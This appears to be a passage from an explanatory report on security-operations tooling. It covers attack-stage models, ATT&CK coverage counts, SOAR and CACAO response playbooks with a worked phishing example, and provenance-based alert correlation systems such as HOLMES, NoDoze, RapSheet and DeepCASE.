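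No single component in the table records the whole attack. The login log is the best record of the guessing, but the attacker cleared it, so a later investigator would need a copy in the SIEM. The network sensor records only the start and end of the attack. Software that examines the disk afterwards also misses parts of it. Wang and colleagues ran a commercial scanner that compares files and settings with known bad ones. Across the ten machines, it earned 43.6% of the available points for finding malicious files, processes and addresses, but only 2.1% for finding ways of surviving a cleanup. For example, an attacker can add a line to a scheduling file, which is a normal part of Linux, and that line may match no malware signature.

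This case also shows that breaking one link doesn't always stop an attack. A strong password would have stopped this one at the start. After the break-in, however, deleting the cron entry would have left the system service and the shell start-up file in place. An attacker can prepare several alternatives within one stage, and defenders have to remove them all. A technician with an independent 80% chance of finding each of the three would find all of them only about half the time. Cutting off the miner's connection would stop the income but leave the attacker with root's password.

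### Attackers who need no payload

Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as an attack in which someone develops a payload to breach a trusted boundary. The miner's owner instead got through the boundary with a password, then brought in his payload. The vulnerability scan of the server found nothing because he had not exploited a patchable software flaw.

The model fits insider attacks less well. A salesman who copies the customer list before he resigns needs no malicious attachment, exploit or backdoor. He starts at the seventh stage, where the Lockheed Martin table lists audit logs, bandwidth limits and decoys, but nothing that would deny him the data. An outsider with a stolen password can skip nearly as many stages. Defenders then have only one or two stages at which to stop the attack, so they lose most of the advantage of having many places to break the chain.

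Hutchins and colleagues presented their model in the context of espionage and did not claim that it covered every intrusion. They also cited two earlier studies that adapted phase-based models to malicious insiders, so attacks that don't fit their stages may just need different ones. ATT&CK doesn't require a fixed order, and it lists the use of valid accounts as a technique. But a rule that matched every valid login would also flag employees' ordinary logins, so detecting this technique depends on knowing what is normal for each account.

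### The same action with a different purpose

Cron entries pose a milder version of this problem. Administrators use them to schedule backups, and an attacker's entry may look much the same. A technique label describes what someone did, and even the tactic attached to it, such as Persistence, is only the aim that person would have if they were an attacker.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with companies, calls such techniques ambiguous. Its *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable traces are not enough to establish malicious intent with a "preponderance of certainty". The problem is most common when attackers use tools already present on a system. The center's *Ambiguous Techniques* (2025) concludes that detection engineers have to infer motive from security logs, and proposes three kinds of context to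 help them:

- Peripheral context comes from outside the network. For the cron entry, it might be a report that the address behind the login had attacked other companies.
- Chain-level context is what happened before and after. A new entry minutes after hundreds of failed logins is much more suspicious than one made during planned maintenance.
- Technique-level context is how the person did it. A backup job has little reason to run a hidden program from a temporary folder.

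The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) added minimum telemetry requirements and a method for scoring how much confidence to place in a log source. The companies that validated the scoring also participated in the project, and some sell detection products, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Chain-level context is the hardest kind for a bounded component to get, because the rule that watches the scheduling file does not normally receive the login log. An engineer can write a combined rule for a sequence of events he expects, but someone still has to connect the events in a sequence he didn't expect. Knowing that an attack is malicious also doesn't reveal the attacker's wider purpose. Wang and colleagues' technique list for the mining server includes Unsecured Credentials (T1552), which covers searching for passwords left on a machine. An attacker who collected passwords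 might want more than processor time. Other schemes, such as the Diamond Model, which relates attackers to their tools and victims, address the attacker's purpose more directly.

### How much a coverage count predicts

Many organizations count the techniques for which they have at least one rule and color them in on a chart. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. To test whether such counts are reliable, they analyzed the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

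| Measure | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Counting only rules the vendor rated high-risk or above | No risk ratings | 25% | 26% |

A chart gives every covered technique the same color, no matter how many rules cover it. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run their code through trusted Windows programs. In each product, about a tenth of the covered techniques had only one rule. The total number of techniques depends on the edition. Carbon Black's rules covered 105 techniques, which would be 46% of the 227 in version 20 if all 105 are still separate entries.

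Covering every technique would be a poor goal. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, and Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of these had no effective method of detection. Another eight took place on other people's systems, such as reading about a company on social media. A vendor could write rules for some of these techniques and improve its coverage score, but the false alarms would take analysts' time away from better alerts.

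The same threat can also get different labels. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, including malicious programs, groups and software flaws, that at least two products named in their rules. The vendors often labeled them differently, and each label was defensible, so an analyst's view of an attack could depend on which product his employer had bought. Wang and colleagues' lists for the SecRespond machines are similarly inconsistent. They include Indicator Removal for a server where the attacker truncated the login log, but omit it for the mining server, where he cleared the log.

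Product tests provide more direct evidence about detection. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analyzed several rounds of MITRE's evaluations, in which testers imitate known attackers against commercial products. The products' visibility into a given technique varied widely between rounds. The study concluded that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage, because attackers can carry out the same one in completely different ways. For example, a rule that detects the command for editing cron entries would count as coverage of T1053.003 but miss an attacker who writes directly to the scheduling file.

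Defenders have largely accepted this criticism. SANS (2024), in a paper hosted by Cymulate, warns that "checking off the boxes" is not an effective way to judge detection, and recommends testing how a particular attacker might use a technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense now proposes measuring how many implementations of a technique a rule catches, as well as the quality of the detection. Virkud and colleagues still consider ATT&CK valuable for explaining alerts. Neither their study nor the analysis of MITRE's evaluations tracked real intrusions to see whether organizations with higher coverage caught more of them. Engineers can still use a low count to find missing rules, but a high count is weak evidence that the rules would catch the next attacker.

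## What can a response playbook do, and where does it break?

The isolation playbook in the laptop case carried out a decision that an analyst had already made. Many playbooks also look up information, choose between courses of action and sometimes close an alert before anyone has read it. The SOAR software that runs them can finish in seconds, but only because an engineer has worked out in advance what each result should trigger.

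### A playbook as a graph

*IC-SECURE* (Kremer, Wudali and colleagues, 2023) describes a playbook as a directed graph, pb = (V, E), a set of points (V) joined by arrows (E). Each point is a module, meaning one security tool configured for use by the SOAR platform. The arrows show which module comes next and under what conditions. A separate set of rules, f: AR → PB, links detection rules (AR) to the playbooks (PB) that their alerts should start.

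In practice the graph contains five kinds of part:

- A trigger starts the playbook, usually when an alert arrives from the SIEM.
- A lookup collects information, such as the reputation of an internet address.
- A condition chooses the next step from the results so far.
- An action changes something, for example by blocking the address.
- An approval makes the playbook wait for a person's answer.

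Kremer and colleagues object that a playbook's relevance to an alert depends on the rules that link the two rather than on the alert's context. An alert of a familiar type starts the usual playbook, even if the details of the case call for a different one.

### The CACAO standard

A company needs a common format to share its playbooks or to keep them when it changes SOAR products. One such format is CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), from the international standards consortium OASIS. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dated November 2023, defines eight types of step. Four are for starting a playbook, ending it, carrying out commands and calling another playbook. The other four control the order of work through parallel branches, an if-condition, a loop, and a switch between several cases.

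An action step names the agent that carries out its commands and may name the targets they apply to. The agent can be a person. In one of the standard's examples, an individual receives the command "Disconnect the machines from the network" and has one minute before the step counts as failed.

CACAO has no separate type for approvals, but an author can build one from a manual step that records yes or no and a condition that checks the answer. The author must also decide what happens if nobody answers. A playbook that keeps waiting may leave a harmful message in people's mailboxes overnight, while one that goes ahead will act without approval whenever the approver is asleep.

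Each step can lead to one step on success and another on failure. OASIS leaves the definition of success to the software that runs the playbook. A reputation lookup that returns "no record" for an address has technically worked, so the playbook may continue as though the address were safe.

Zych, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2023), in *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks*, note that the CACAO standard has no concept of triggers, so the rules that start a playbook stay in the SOAR product. They also note that even a simple playbook takes hundreds of lines of JSON, a text format for structured data, which makes it hard to write and maintain without a diagram. According to COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, SOARCA, a program that runs CACAO playbooks, supports only part of the standard so far.

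Sleeba and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, surveyed aids for police officers who respond to cybercrime. They concluded that playbook standards like CACAO make procedures more repeatable but focus on technical execution rather than contextual reasoning.

### A phishing playbook, step by step

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into revealing a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. Suppose the company in the laptop case automates its handling of messages that employees report as suspicious, and two reports arrive on the same morning.

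The first concerns a parcel notice with a link to a fake login page. The second concerns a message from a printing firm that has supplied the company for six years. An attacker has stolen the password of a clerk at the firm, read her email, and replied from her account in a thread about a genuine invoice. The reply includes a PDF with new bank details. A finance employee finds the change odd and reports it.

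| Step | CACAO step type | Parcel notice | Message from the printing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the report | Start; the trigger is in the SOAR product | Four employees report it | One employee reports it |
| 2. Extract the sender, links and attachments | Action | One link | One PDF |
| 3. Check whether the message really came from the sender's domain, and look up its contents | Parallel actions | Wrong domain; link on a list of phishing pages | Correct domain with a clean record; no record of the PDF |
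| 4. Is any result bad? | If-condition | Yes, go to step 5 | No, go to step 7 |
| 5. Ask an analyst to approve deletion | Manual action, then if-condition | Analyst approves | Skipped |
| 6. Delete all copies, block the link and reset the passwords of anyone who used it | Actions and a call to another playbook | Done; go to step 8 | Skipped |
| 7. Is the sender a known partner? | If-condition | Skipped | Yes; a "no" would have sent it to an analyst |
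| 8. Reply to the employee and close the ticket | Action, then end | "We have removed the message" | "The message is safe" |

The playbook handles the parcel notice well, since an analyst makes one decision and software does the searching and deleting. Step 7 also had a sensible purpose, because employees report many ordinary invoices and newsletters, and someone would otherwise have to read them all.

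Every lookup on the second message was accurate. The message came from the printing firm's domain, which had a clean record, and no service had a record of the PDF because the attacker had made it that morning. Reputation services report what others have already observed, and nobody had yet noticed the theft of the clerk's password.

The automatic reply is worse than no reply. The employee had noticed the one suspicious detail, and the security team told her not to worry about it. She will probably pay the invoice. No analyst has read the message, and its closed ticket looks like the tickets for harmless invoices.

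### What another branch can and cannot fix

An engineer could add a branch that sends every message about bank details to an analyst, which would have caught this attack. The attacker might instead ask for confidential drawings, or send a link to a login page on a file-sharing service that the printing firm often uses. The engineer has to think of each variation in advance and add a branch for it.

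A playbook can separate two cases only if they differ in the data it collects. If a genuine message and a fraudulent one give the same results at every lookup, they will follow the same path however many branches the playbook has. The company can then only close both or send both to an analyst. Suppose one in 3,000 messages that employees report from known partners is an attack. If each message takes ten minutes to review, analysts would spend 500 hours for every attack. That could be reasonable for messages about large payments but would be hard to justify for newsletters.

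New evidence can separate the two cases. Someone could call the printing firm, on a number the company already had, and ask whether it had changed banks. A CACAO playbook can include this call as a manual step. The engineer who adds it has to consider what an attacker might want from a supplier's mailbox and who would know that the request was false. AI triage agents can also add evidence that reputation lookups lack, because they interpret the wording of a message.

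### The Oak Ridge study of six SOAR tools

Most phishing resembles the parcel notice more than the printing firm's message, and a playbook ought to save time on such routine cases. Bridges, Rice and colleagues tested whether it does at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in what they describe as the first hands-on user study of SOAR tools (*Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, 2022). The market research company Gartner had coined the term only in 2017. The US Navy funded the study as the final round of a competition with a $750,000 prize. Navy staff had narrowed the field by watching videos of 11 tools, and the rules kept the six commercial finalists anonymous.

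The researchers built a simulated company network of about 50 virtual machines, with a SIEM, EDR, network intrusion detection and a ticketing system. Of the 24 participants, 21 came from four Navy SOCs and three were laboratory staff who also helped run the study. Each vendor received the written procedures for the tasks and had 13 working days to prepare and install its tool.

Participants did five types of task:

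- They decided whether a network alert was real and which machines it affected. Without SOAR, this took about an hour.
- They sorted files into benign, suspicious and malicious, which took about 15 minutes by hand.
- They examined suspicious files further in a sandbox, a closed environment for running malware.
- They used recorded network traffic to write a report on a suspicious machine, which took at least an hour by hand.
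- They shared a finished report with a colleague at another SOC, using the SOAR tools' own functions.

A script recorded the active window every second, so the researchers could measure how long each investigation took and how often the analyst switched windows. They counted switches because analysts who move between programs have to keep the evidence in their heads. They also graded every ticket against a model answer. The study covered more than 200 hours of investigation and produced 68 user-tool tests, with up to 75 measurements each.

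| Measure | Result compared with working without SOAR |
|---|---|
| Investigation time | Clearly shorter with four tools, no worse with the other two |
| Switches between windows | Clearly fewer with four tools, no worse with the other two |
| Accuracy and completeness of tickets | Worse with all six tools |
| Survey ratings by users | Lower for two tools |

Bridges and colleagues converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing averages, so these results do not measure the minutes or percentage of an analyst's time that a tool would save. The comparison is also limited because only six of the 68 rows of data come from tests without SOAR. The clearest gain was in sorting files, which became almost instantaneous because the tools could automate the whole sequence.

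Ticket quality fell because some tools filled in a field during one investigation and left it blank in the next. Bridges and colleagues suspect that analysts trusted the automatic entries, and expect better configuration and training to solve the problem. Until a center fixes it, faster triage may create work later, because a tier 2 analyst who takes over a case depends on the ticket.

Local configuration made a large difference. Tools that connected well to the data sources and the ticketing system tended to be more efficient. Tools whose playbooks the researchers had rated highly at installation tended to be less efficient, though with only six tools this could be chance. The result suggests that buyers should not judge a playbook by how finished it looks in a demonstration. Bridges and colleagues cite Gartner's advice that an organization begin with several clear uses, so it knows which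 data sources to connect first.

Participants also performed slightly worse with the tools they preferred. Automation was the most wanted feature in a survey before the hands-on tests, but after using the tools, several participants worried about having too much of it. One asked for "a double check option, in case there was an automation error".

These tools are several years old, so the study is weak evidence about how fast or accurate current products are. The vendors had less than three weeks to do work that a real center would continue for months, and nearly all the participants came from one navy. Because the tasks followed written procedures, the study measured how much SOAR speeds up work that someone already knows how to do. It did not test how a tool handles an attack like the one from the printing firm.

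### Five kinds of failure

The playbook's author had not foreseen a case like the printing firm's message, but playbooks also fail in cases their authors fully understood.

| Failure | Example in the phishing playbook | Would another branch help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen case | An attacker writes from a trusted partner's account | Only if the playbook collects data that reveal the difference |
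| Changed tool interface | A reputation service renames its "verdict" field, so the condition finds nothing bad | A branch for missing answers would limit the harm, but someone still has to repair the connection |
| Missing local context | The playbook resets the password of an account that also runs the payroll | Yes, once someone tells the engineer about the account |
| Harmful automatic action | The playbook blocks a file-sharing service that the whole company uses | An approval would help if the analyst can see what the block affects |
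| Procedure nobody maintains | The list of partners still includes a firm that the company dropped two years ago | No, because every branch adds to the maintenance |

A playbook reaches each tool through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests the tool accepts from other programs, and these interfaces often change. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *CCR*, cite a study of 2,224 API descriptions that found 251 versions with changes that could break existing connections. In 87% of these versions, the provider had not first marked the old operation as outdated. A SOC may therefore learn about a change only when its playbook stops working.

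Sometimes a playbook fails but appears to keep working. In the Oak Ridge study, researchers cut the internet connection and started a malware playbook on each of six tools. One tool finished and listed the queries that had failed. Three stalled, one without an error message, and a cloud-based tool could not start. The sixth finished with an incorrect result. That is the most dangerous outcome, since an analyst will probably notice a stalled playbook sooner than a wrong answer. An engineer can reduce the risk by treating "no answer" and "clean" as different results in every condition the playbook checks.

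Companies can't simply download good playbooks, mainly because playbooks depend on local context. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they work elsewhere. Some changes are technical, such as updating a firewall's address. Others depend on facts that may not be recorded in any system, such as which account runs the payroll. It is easy to add a conditional branch for that account, but an engineer may not learn about the account until salaries go unpaid.

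Automatic actions can do more damage than a mistaken lookup, because a SOAR platform can hold credentials for many tools. Zych and colleagues warn that shared connections to tools could include malicious or mistaken target addresses, credentials with too many rights, or destructive operations mislabeled as harmless. They identified these risks while designing a registry, not from observed incidents. An attacker might also provoke a harmful action deliberately. For example, if he sends phishing messages that link to the company's own customer portal, a poorly designed playbook could block the portal.

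An approval step protects against this only while the analyst pays attention. After 200 correct requests to block a link, he may approve the next one without reading it. Engineers can also prepare for mistakes by writing steps that undo an action. Whether a machine may take an action without approval should depend partly on how easily someone can undo it. OASIS recommends considering such rollback steps when one of several parallel branches fails. Without them, a playbook might delete a message from half the mailboxes and then stop.

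Analysts are the people best able to maintain playbooks, but according to Kremer and colleagues, the daily load of alerts leaves them no time to do it. Investigative playbooks only collect context and may need few changes. Response playbooks need more because they have to keep up with new kinds of attack. Complex playbooks are also harder to maintain. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles that number, so an engineer who keeps adding exceptions will soon be unable to test every combination. CACAO has an optional field for the person responsible for each step and requires a date for each new version. A manager can use these to find old playbooks, but still has to give someone the time to revise them.

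### Machine-written playbooks

Several research groups have tried to automate part of playbook writing. Kremer and colleagues built IC-SECURE, which suggests the next module while an analyst assembles a playbook. It uses the alert, the unfinished playbook graph and the module that the next one will follow. They tested it on three sets of existing playbooks by checking whether it could reconstruct the original connections between modules. Its first suggestion was correct more than 80% of the time, and its top three suggestions included over 92% of the correct modules.

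An analyst still has to choose among the suggestions. If the first suggestion had an independent 80% chance of being right at each of ten steps, always accepting it would reproduce the whole playbook only about 11% of the time. The test also used existing playbooks as the correct answers, so a high score shows that the system can imitate what engineers have already written. That is useful for routine alerts, but a high score is little evidence of how the system's playbooks would handle a new attack.

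*From Legacy to Standard* (2025) uses large language models to convert existing playbooks into CACAO, which could spare a company much rewriting when it changes products. But a faithful conversion would also preserve the old playbook's mistakes, such as a rule that messages from known partners are safe.

Zych and colleagues worked on connections to tools instead of whole playbooks. For their public registry, they generated 713 CACAO connectors, one for each operation in the APIs of eight security services and products. Ordinary code extracted the technical facts from each API's description, while a language model chose names, interpreted login requirements and labeled each operation's purpose. All 713 connectors conformed to the CACAO format, 32 of them after the model corrected an error. In tests with a local server, 675 of the connectors produced well-formed requests.

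A second converter, which used only fixed rules, did better on the mechanical parts. Its connectors scored 99.6% for agreement with the original API descriptions, compared with 91.5% for the version that used the model. Some of this gap came from a flaw in the scoring and from changes by the model that may have been improvements. The model's clearest advantage was in purpose labels, which it assigned to 53% of operations, while the fixed rules assigned none. The results support using rules for anything an API's description states outright and a model for the parts that need interpretation.

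A well-formed request may still fail on a real system. The researchers tested only one of the connectors with live requests. It looks up public records of software flaws, and all five requests succeeded. About 65% of the connectors lacked a directly usable target address. For example, one product's description left the host blank for each customer to fill in. No independent expert reviewed the connectors, and the researchers did not run them on a SOAR platform.

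Generating all 713 connectors with the model cost $18.60, or less than three cents each, not counting human review. At that price, a company could generate new connectors whenever a vendor changed an API and spend most of its effort on testing them. This would not help with the printing firm's message, because a repaired connector would return the same clean result.

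## Can software join scattered alerts into one attack?

A playbook usually starts from a single alert, so it would treat Monday's alert from the finance laptop and Thursday's alert from the file server as separate cases. Correlation means joining alerts that may belong together. The simplest rules join alerts that share a machine or an account and occur within a set time of each other. If both alerts involve the finance employee's account, a rule that groups alerts by account over a week would join them, but a rule that covers only a day would not.

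A longer window also collects more harmless alerts. If the employee's accounting add-in causes two benign triggers a day, a window of one working week collects ten of them along with the two alerts that matter. Shared accounts are worse, because a backup account that logs in to every server could join alerts from the whole company. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) note in *HOLMES* that SIEM systems often correlate alerts by readily available indicators such as timestamps, which they consider too imprecise to piece together attack steps that take place on different machines over weeks or months.

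Simple rules can also join unrelated activities. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes an example staged at NEC Labs America, a corporate research laboratory. A front-desk employee looking for a PDF reader downloads WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and spreads to other machines. Her computer slows down, so she calls technical support, and a technician runs a diagnostic tool on it. The malware and the tool each raise an alert for an unusual connection to another machine. A rule based on host and time would merge the two alerts, and an analyst who read them one at a time would see little difference between them. But the malware came from a malicious website, while the tool came from the company's own software store.

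### Tracing an alert backward and forward

A provenance graph records such origins. Its points are processes, files and network connections, and its arrows show which of them caused or fed which others. Software builds the graph from the operating system's audit logs. If nobody isolated the finance laptop for ten minutes, its graph might contain these arrows:

| Time | From | To | What happened |
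|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Connection to the mail server | Mail client | Message arrives |
| 9:03 | Mail client | Invoice document | Client saves the attachment |
| 9:04 | Invoice document | Word processor | Employee opens it |
| 9:04 | Word processor | Command shell | Shell starts; EDR raises its alert |
| 9:05 | Command shell | Unfamiliar server | Shell connects |
| 9:09 | Command shell | Start-up entry | Shell arranges to run again after a restart |
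| 9:12 | Command shell | Archive of supplier records | Shell writes the file |

Backward tracing follows the arrows in reverse, from the alert through the word processor and the document to the message. Forward tracing follows them from the shell to the damage, which here includes the start-up entry and the archive. The times matter because an event at 9:12 cannot have caused one at 9:04.

Whether the graph also reaches Thursday's alert depends on how the intruder got to the file server. If he connected from the laptop, the connection joins the two machines' graphs. If he copied the employee's password and later logged in from his own computer, the link between the two events runs through a machine the company cannot observe. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who enters at several points can leave separate graphs, and that joining them may take further analysis.

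Long-running programs cause the opposite problem, in which almost everything appears connected. Suppose the mail client has been open since morning and has received 200 messages and saved ten attachments. The audit log records each incoming message and each saved attachment, but not which message contained which attachment. To avoid missing a real link, tracing software has to treat every earlier message as a possible source of each attachment. That makes up to 2,000 possible links, of which ten are real. Each false link leads to further files and programs, so the errors multiply.

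Researchers call this dependency explosion. On the day of the WannaCry exercise, the graph behind an average alert had about 2,000 points. Earlier researchers tried to divide a program's running time into smaller units, such as one per message. According to Hassan and colleagues, those methods require changing the programs, which companies often cannot do with proprietary software. More recent systems keep the uncertain links and try to identify the ones that deserve an analyst's attention.

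### Scoring a chain by attack stages

HOLMES looks for chains that resemble the stages of an attack. It has 16 rules that each assign an activity to one of seven stages, from the initial compromise to the removal of traces. Starting a command shell counts as establishing a foothold only if the graph connects the shell to an initial compromise. A shell that an administrator opens from the desktop does not match the rule.

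HOLMES also estimates the attacker's control over a chain by counting the fewest programs he would have to take over to control every process on it. The word processor started the shell, so he needs to take over only the word processor, and the count is one. If someone else starts a log-reading tool that later opens an error log written by the word processor, the attacker would have to take over that tool as well, and the count is two. HOLMES discards links whose count exceeds a limit, which Milajerdi and colleagues set at three.

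It then gives the whole chain a score:

score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

S is the severity of the most serious activity found at each stage: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high, 10 for critical and 1 if there is none. The weights w rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. If HOLMES rated the laptop's initial compromise as critical and the shell as medium, the score would be 10^1.1 × 6^1.2, or about 108. If the intruder then explored the machine and HOLMES rated that activity as high, the score would rise to about 1,990. The alarm threshold in a live test was 1,378, so HOLMES would not have raised an alarm until the intruder started exploring. Waiting for more stages reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time.

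RapSheet applies a similar idea to the alerts of a commercial product, Symantec's EDR. Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020), in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, describe how it works:

1. It finds a process that raised an alert and has no earlier alert behind it in the graph.
2. It collects all the alerts that follow from that process and puts them in order of time.
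3. It scores each alert as twice its severity plus the likelihood that such an attack succeeds, each on a scale of 1 to 5.
4. It finds the longest sequence of alerts whose ATT&CK tactics appear in the order of an attack, and multiplies their scores.

Four alerts that score 9 each and appear in attack order would give a combined score of 9⁴, or 6,561. In reverse order they would give only 9, because no two of them fit the expected sequence. An attacker cannot lower the score by adding irrelevant actions between his steps, since the alerts need not be consecutive. He could try to perform the steps in an unusual order, but many depend on earlier ones. For example, he has to find another machine before he can move to it.

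RapSheet also addresses the deletion of old logs, which defeats any tracing method. By default, Symantec's product reserved one gigabyte for logs on each machine, enough for a couple of days to a week. RapSheet removes finished processes and files if neither they nor the events that led to them triggered an alert, but keeps the connections that may be needed to trace current and future alerts. On average this shrank the graphs by 63%, so the same space could hold records for about 2.7 times as long. The method relies on the EDR to raise an alert at each important step. If the intruder's first step raised none, RapSheet may delete the only record that connects it to a later step.

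### Scoring a chain by how rare its steps are

NoDoze has no list of attack stages. It asks how often each step in a path has happened before in the same company. For each step, it calculates:

M(step) = times this exact step occurred ÷ times the same source did the same kind of thing to any target

It counts a step at most once per machine per day, so an attacker cannot make an action look common by repeating it thousands of times. NoDoze then combines the steps:

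regularity(path) = product over all steps of IN(source) × M(step) × OUT(target)

anomaly(path) = 1 − regularity(path)

IN and OUT are weights between 0 and 1 that reflect how the source and target usually receive and send information. Executable files and known malicious addresses get low weights, which raise the anomaly score. Hassan and colleagues also correct for path length, because multiplying more fractions would otherwise make every long path look suspicious.

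With the weights and the length correction set to 1, and with invented frequencies, the calculation for a three-step path looks like this:

| | Attacker's document | Accounting add-in |
|---|---|---|
| Mail client starts the word processor | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Word processor starts a shell | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shell connects to a server | 0.01 (rarely contacted) | 0.5 (accounting server) |
| Regularity | 0.00008 | 0.004 |
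| Anomaly | 0.99992 | 0.996 |

The EDR rule checked only the second step, which is identical in both cases. The third step makes the add-in's path 50 times more regular. Both anomaly scores are close to 1, so NoDoze has to rank alerts against each other or use a carefully chosen threshold.

The formula gives a path the highest suspicion score, 1, if any step in it is new, however ordinary the other steps are. If no machine had ever contacted the attacker's server, M for that step would be 0 and the path would score 1. A path that included the first connection to a new payroll service would get the same score.

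NoDoze can also separate alerts that belong together. Suppose the shell on the laptop starts one program that copies passwords and another that searches for other machines. Neither program caused the other, so they lie on different paths. Hassan and colleagues found that scoring single paths sometimes missed the full context of an attack for this reason. Their system, RapSheet, therefore groups everything that descends from the first process that triggered an alert.

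### Learning from an analyst's earlier answers

Many network sensors cannot see which process caused an event, and a company may have no EDR on employees' own devices. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses only the order of security events on each device. Its example is a sequence of four events: a link to a newly registered website, a download with a certificate that no outside authority has confirmed, a compressed program, and regular contact with a server. Each event has an innocent explanation, such as a start-up's new site or a program checking for updates, but the whole sequence is much harder to explain.

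DeepCASE trains a neural network to predict each event from up to ten events that preceded it on the same device within a day. The network uses a technique called attention to learn how much weight to give each earlier event. When the prediction is correct, DeepCASE uses these weights as evidence of which earlier events were relevant. It then clusters similar sequences, and an analyst examines a few from each cluster and labels the whole cluster as harmless or malicious. Later sequences that match a cluster receive its label automatically. If the network cannot predict an event, the sequence goes to the analyst.

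This saves work because an analyst needs to judge a familiar pattern only once. But if the analyst wrongly labels a cluster harmless, DeepCASE will dismiss every similar sequence that follows. It is also limited by its short memory. Van Ede and colleagues cite data with an average of 170 security events per device per day. If these were evenly spaced, its ten-event memory would cover less than an hour and a half. DeepCASE would not connect Monday's alert with Thursday's, because they occurred on different devices and too far apart in time.

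### How good is the evidence?

The published results are impressive, but the tests differ so much that they cannot show which system is best.

| System | Test | Reduction | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | 9 staged attacks on 7 machines, then a two-week live exercise | About 3 million events in one five-day log to 86 suspicious steps | None observed |
| NoDoze | 364 alerts from 191 machines over 5 days, 50 of them from staged attacks | 84% of false alarms | None of the 50 |
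| RapSheet | 58,096 alerts from 34 machines over a week, joined into 681 groups, 5 of them from staged attacks | 97.8% of false groups | None of the 5 |
| DeepCASE | Security events from 20 organizations over 5 months | 90.53% of analysts' manual work | Risk underestimated in under 0.001% of cases |

HOLMES had the most demanding test of missed attacks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized the exercises, and professional testers carried out the attacks. In the first set of data, the lowest-scoring attack reached 608 and the highest-scoring harmless activity reached 338, so Milajerdi and colleagues chose a threshold between them. For the live exercise, they fixed all the settings in advance without knowing what the attackers would do. The threshold rose to 1,378 because this exercise allowed movement between machines. The attack that scored 608 would have fallen below the new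 threshold. It was unfinished and did no harm, but a SOC would still want to know about it.

The NoDoze and RapSheet researchers already knew which alerts were real when they chose the thresholds in the table. They set each threshold low enough to keep every attack, so the absence of misses is weak evidence that either system would catch the next one. RapSheet was also tested on only five attack groups, three of which came from slightly different runs of the same exercise. Even a system that missed 45% of attacks would catch five in a row about one time in 20.

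The number of false alarms that passed the threshold is more informative. RapSheet kept about 15 false groups along with the five real ones, so an analyst would have read about 20 groups instead of 58,096 alerts. One real attack ranked 15th, so at least ten harmless groups ranked above it. NoDoze kept about 50 false alarms along with its 50 true alerts, but that ratio reflects the unusually large number of staged attacks. If NoDoze performed equally well on the worked example's 10 true and 1,000 false alerts a day, only about 6% of the alerts it kept would be real.

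DeepCASE's error rate is measured over all events, so it cannot show what share of attacks a company would miss. A rate of 0.001% means ten errors in a million events, and the same worked example has only ten malicious events a day.

The labels are another weakness. Hassan and colleagues examined the alerts on the three machines that Symantec's testers had attacked, and counted every alert unrelated to those attacks as false. A real intruder on one of the other 31 machines would therefore have counted as a false alarm. The researchers had little choice, since nobody can investigate tens of thousands of alerts thoroughly, but their false-alarm figures depend on the assumption that there were no other attackers.

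NoDoze also assumes that the underlying detector never misses an attack. It can only rank the alerts it receives, and the colleague's laptop raised none, so NoDoze would have had nothing to trace there. *After the Breach* (2024), a survey of research on incident response, criticizes automated investigation systems more broadly for assuming access to all data and a log of every event.

Much of the later research has used public data from DARPA's Transparent Computing program, which organized the HOLMES exercises, or from a later DARPA exercise called OpTC. Because so many systems are tested on the same few staged attacks, researchers may tailor their methods to those attacks. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared published provenance-based detectors and found that a much simpler one could match them. Researchers therefore need to show that a complicated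 model has an advantage over a simple one on the same data.

Attackers can also evade several graph-based detectors by imitating normal activity, as Goyal, Han and colleagues showed in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). If a detector compares a program's surroundings with those of ordinary programs, an attacker can mislead it by surrounding his own actions with enough ordinary ones. NoDoze's researchers excluded attacks made up entirely of steps that are normal in the company, and left them to the detector that raises the alerts.

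Attacks can be harder to trace in a working SOC than in research. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* that most academic work uses detailed logs from Linux and similar systems. Windows produces far noisier graphs, and the less detailed records of commercial EDR products make tracing even harder. Earlier, RapSheet's researchers had to collect messages between Windows components separately, because without them the graphs of many attacks broke into disconnected pieces.

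*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that triage based on provenance can also be slow, taking more than a minute per alert. At one minute each, the 4,500 alerts a day in Fuchs's calculation would need 75 hours of processing. A company could divide the work among several computers, or build graphs only for alerts that faster filters had kept.

### What a causal chain leaves open

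All four systems can only group, rank or dismiss alerts. They still do part of the work of judging an attack as a whole, because they combine evidence that a tier 1 analyst would otherwise have to collect from several screens. A good graph can show the incident lead which message the attack came from, which files the shell touched and which machines need isolating.

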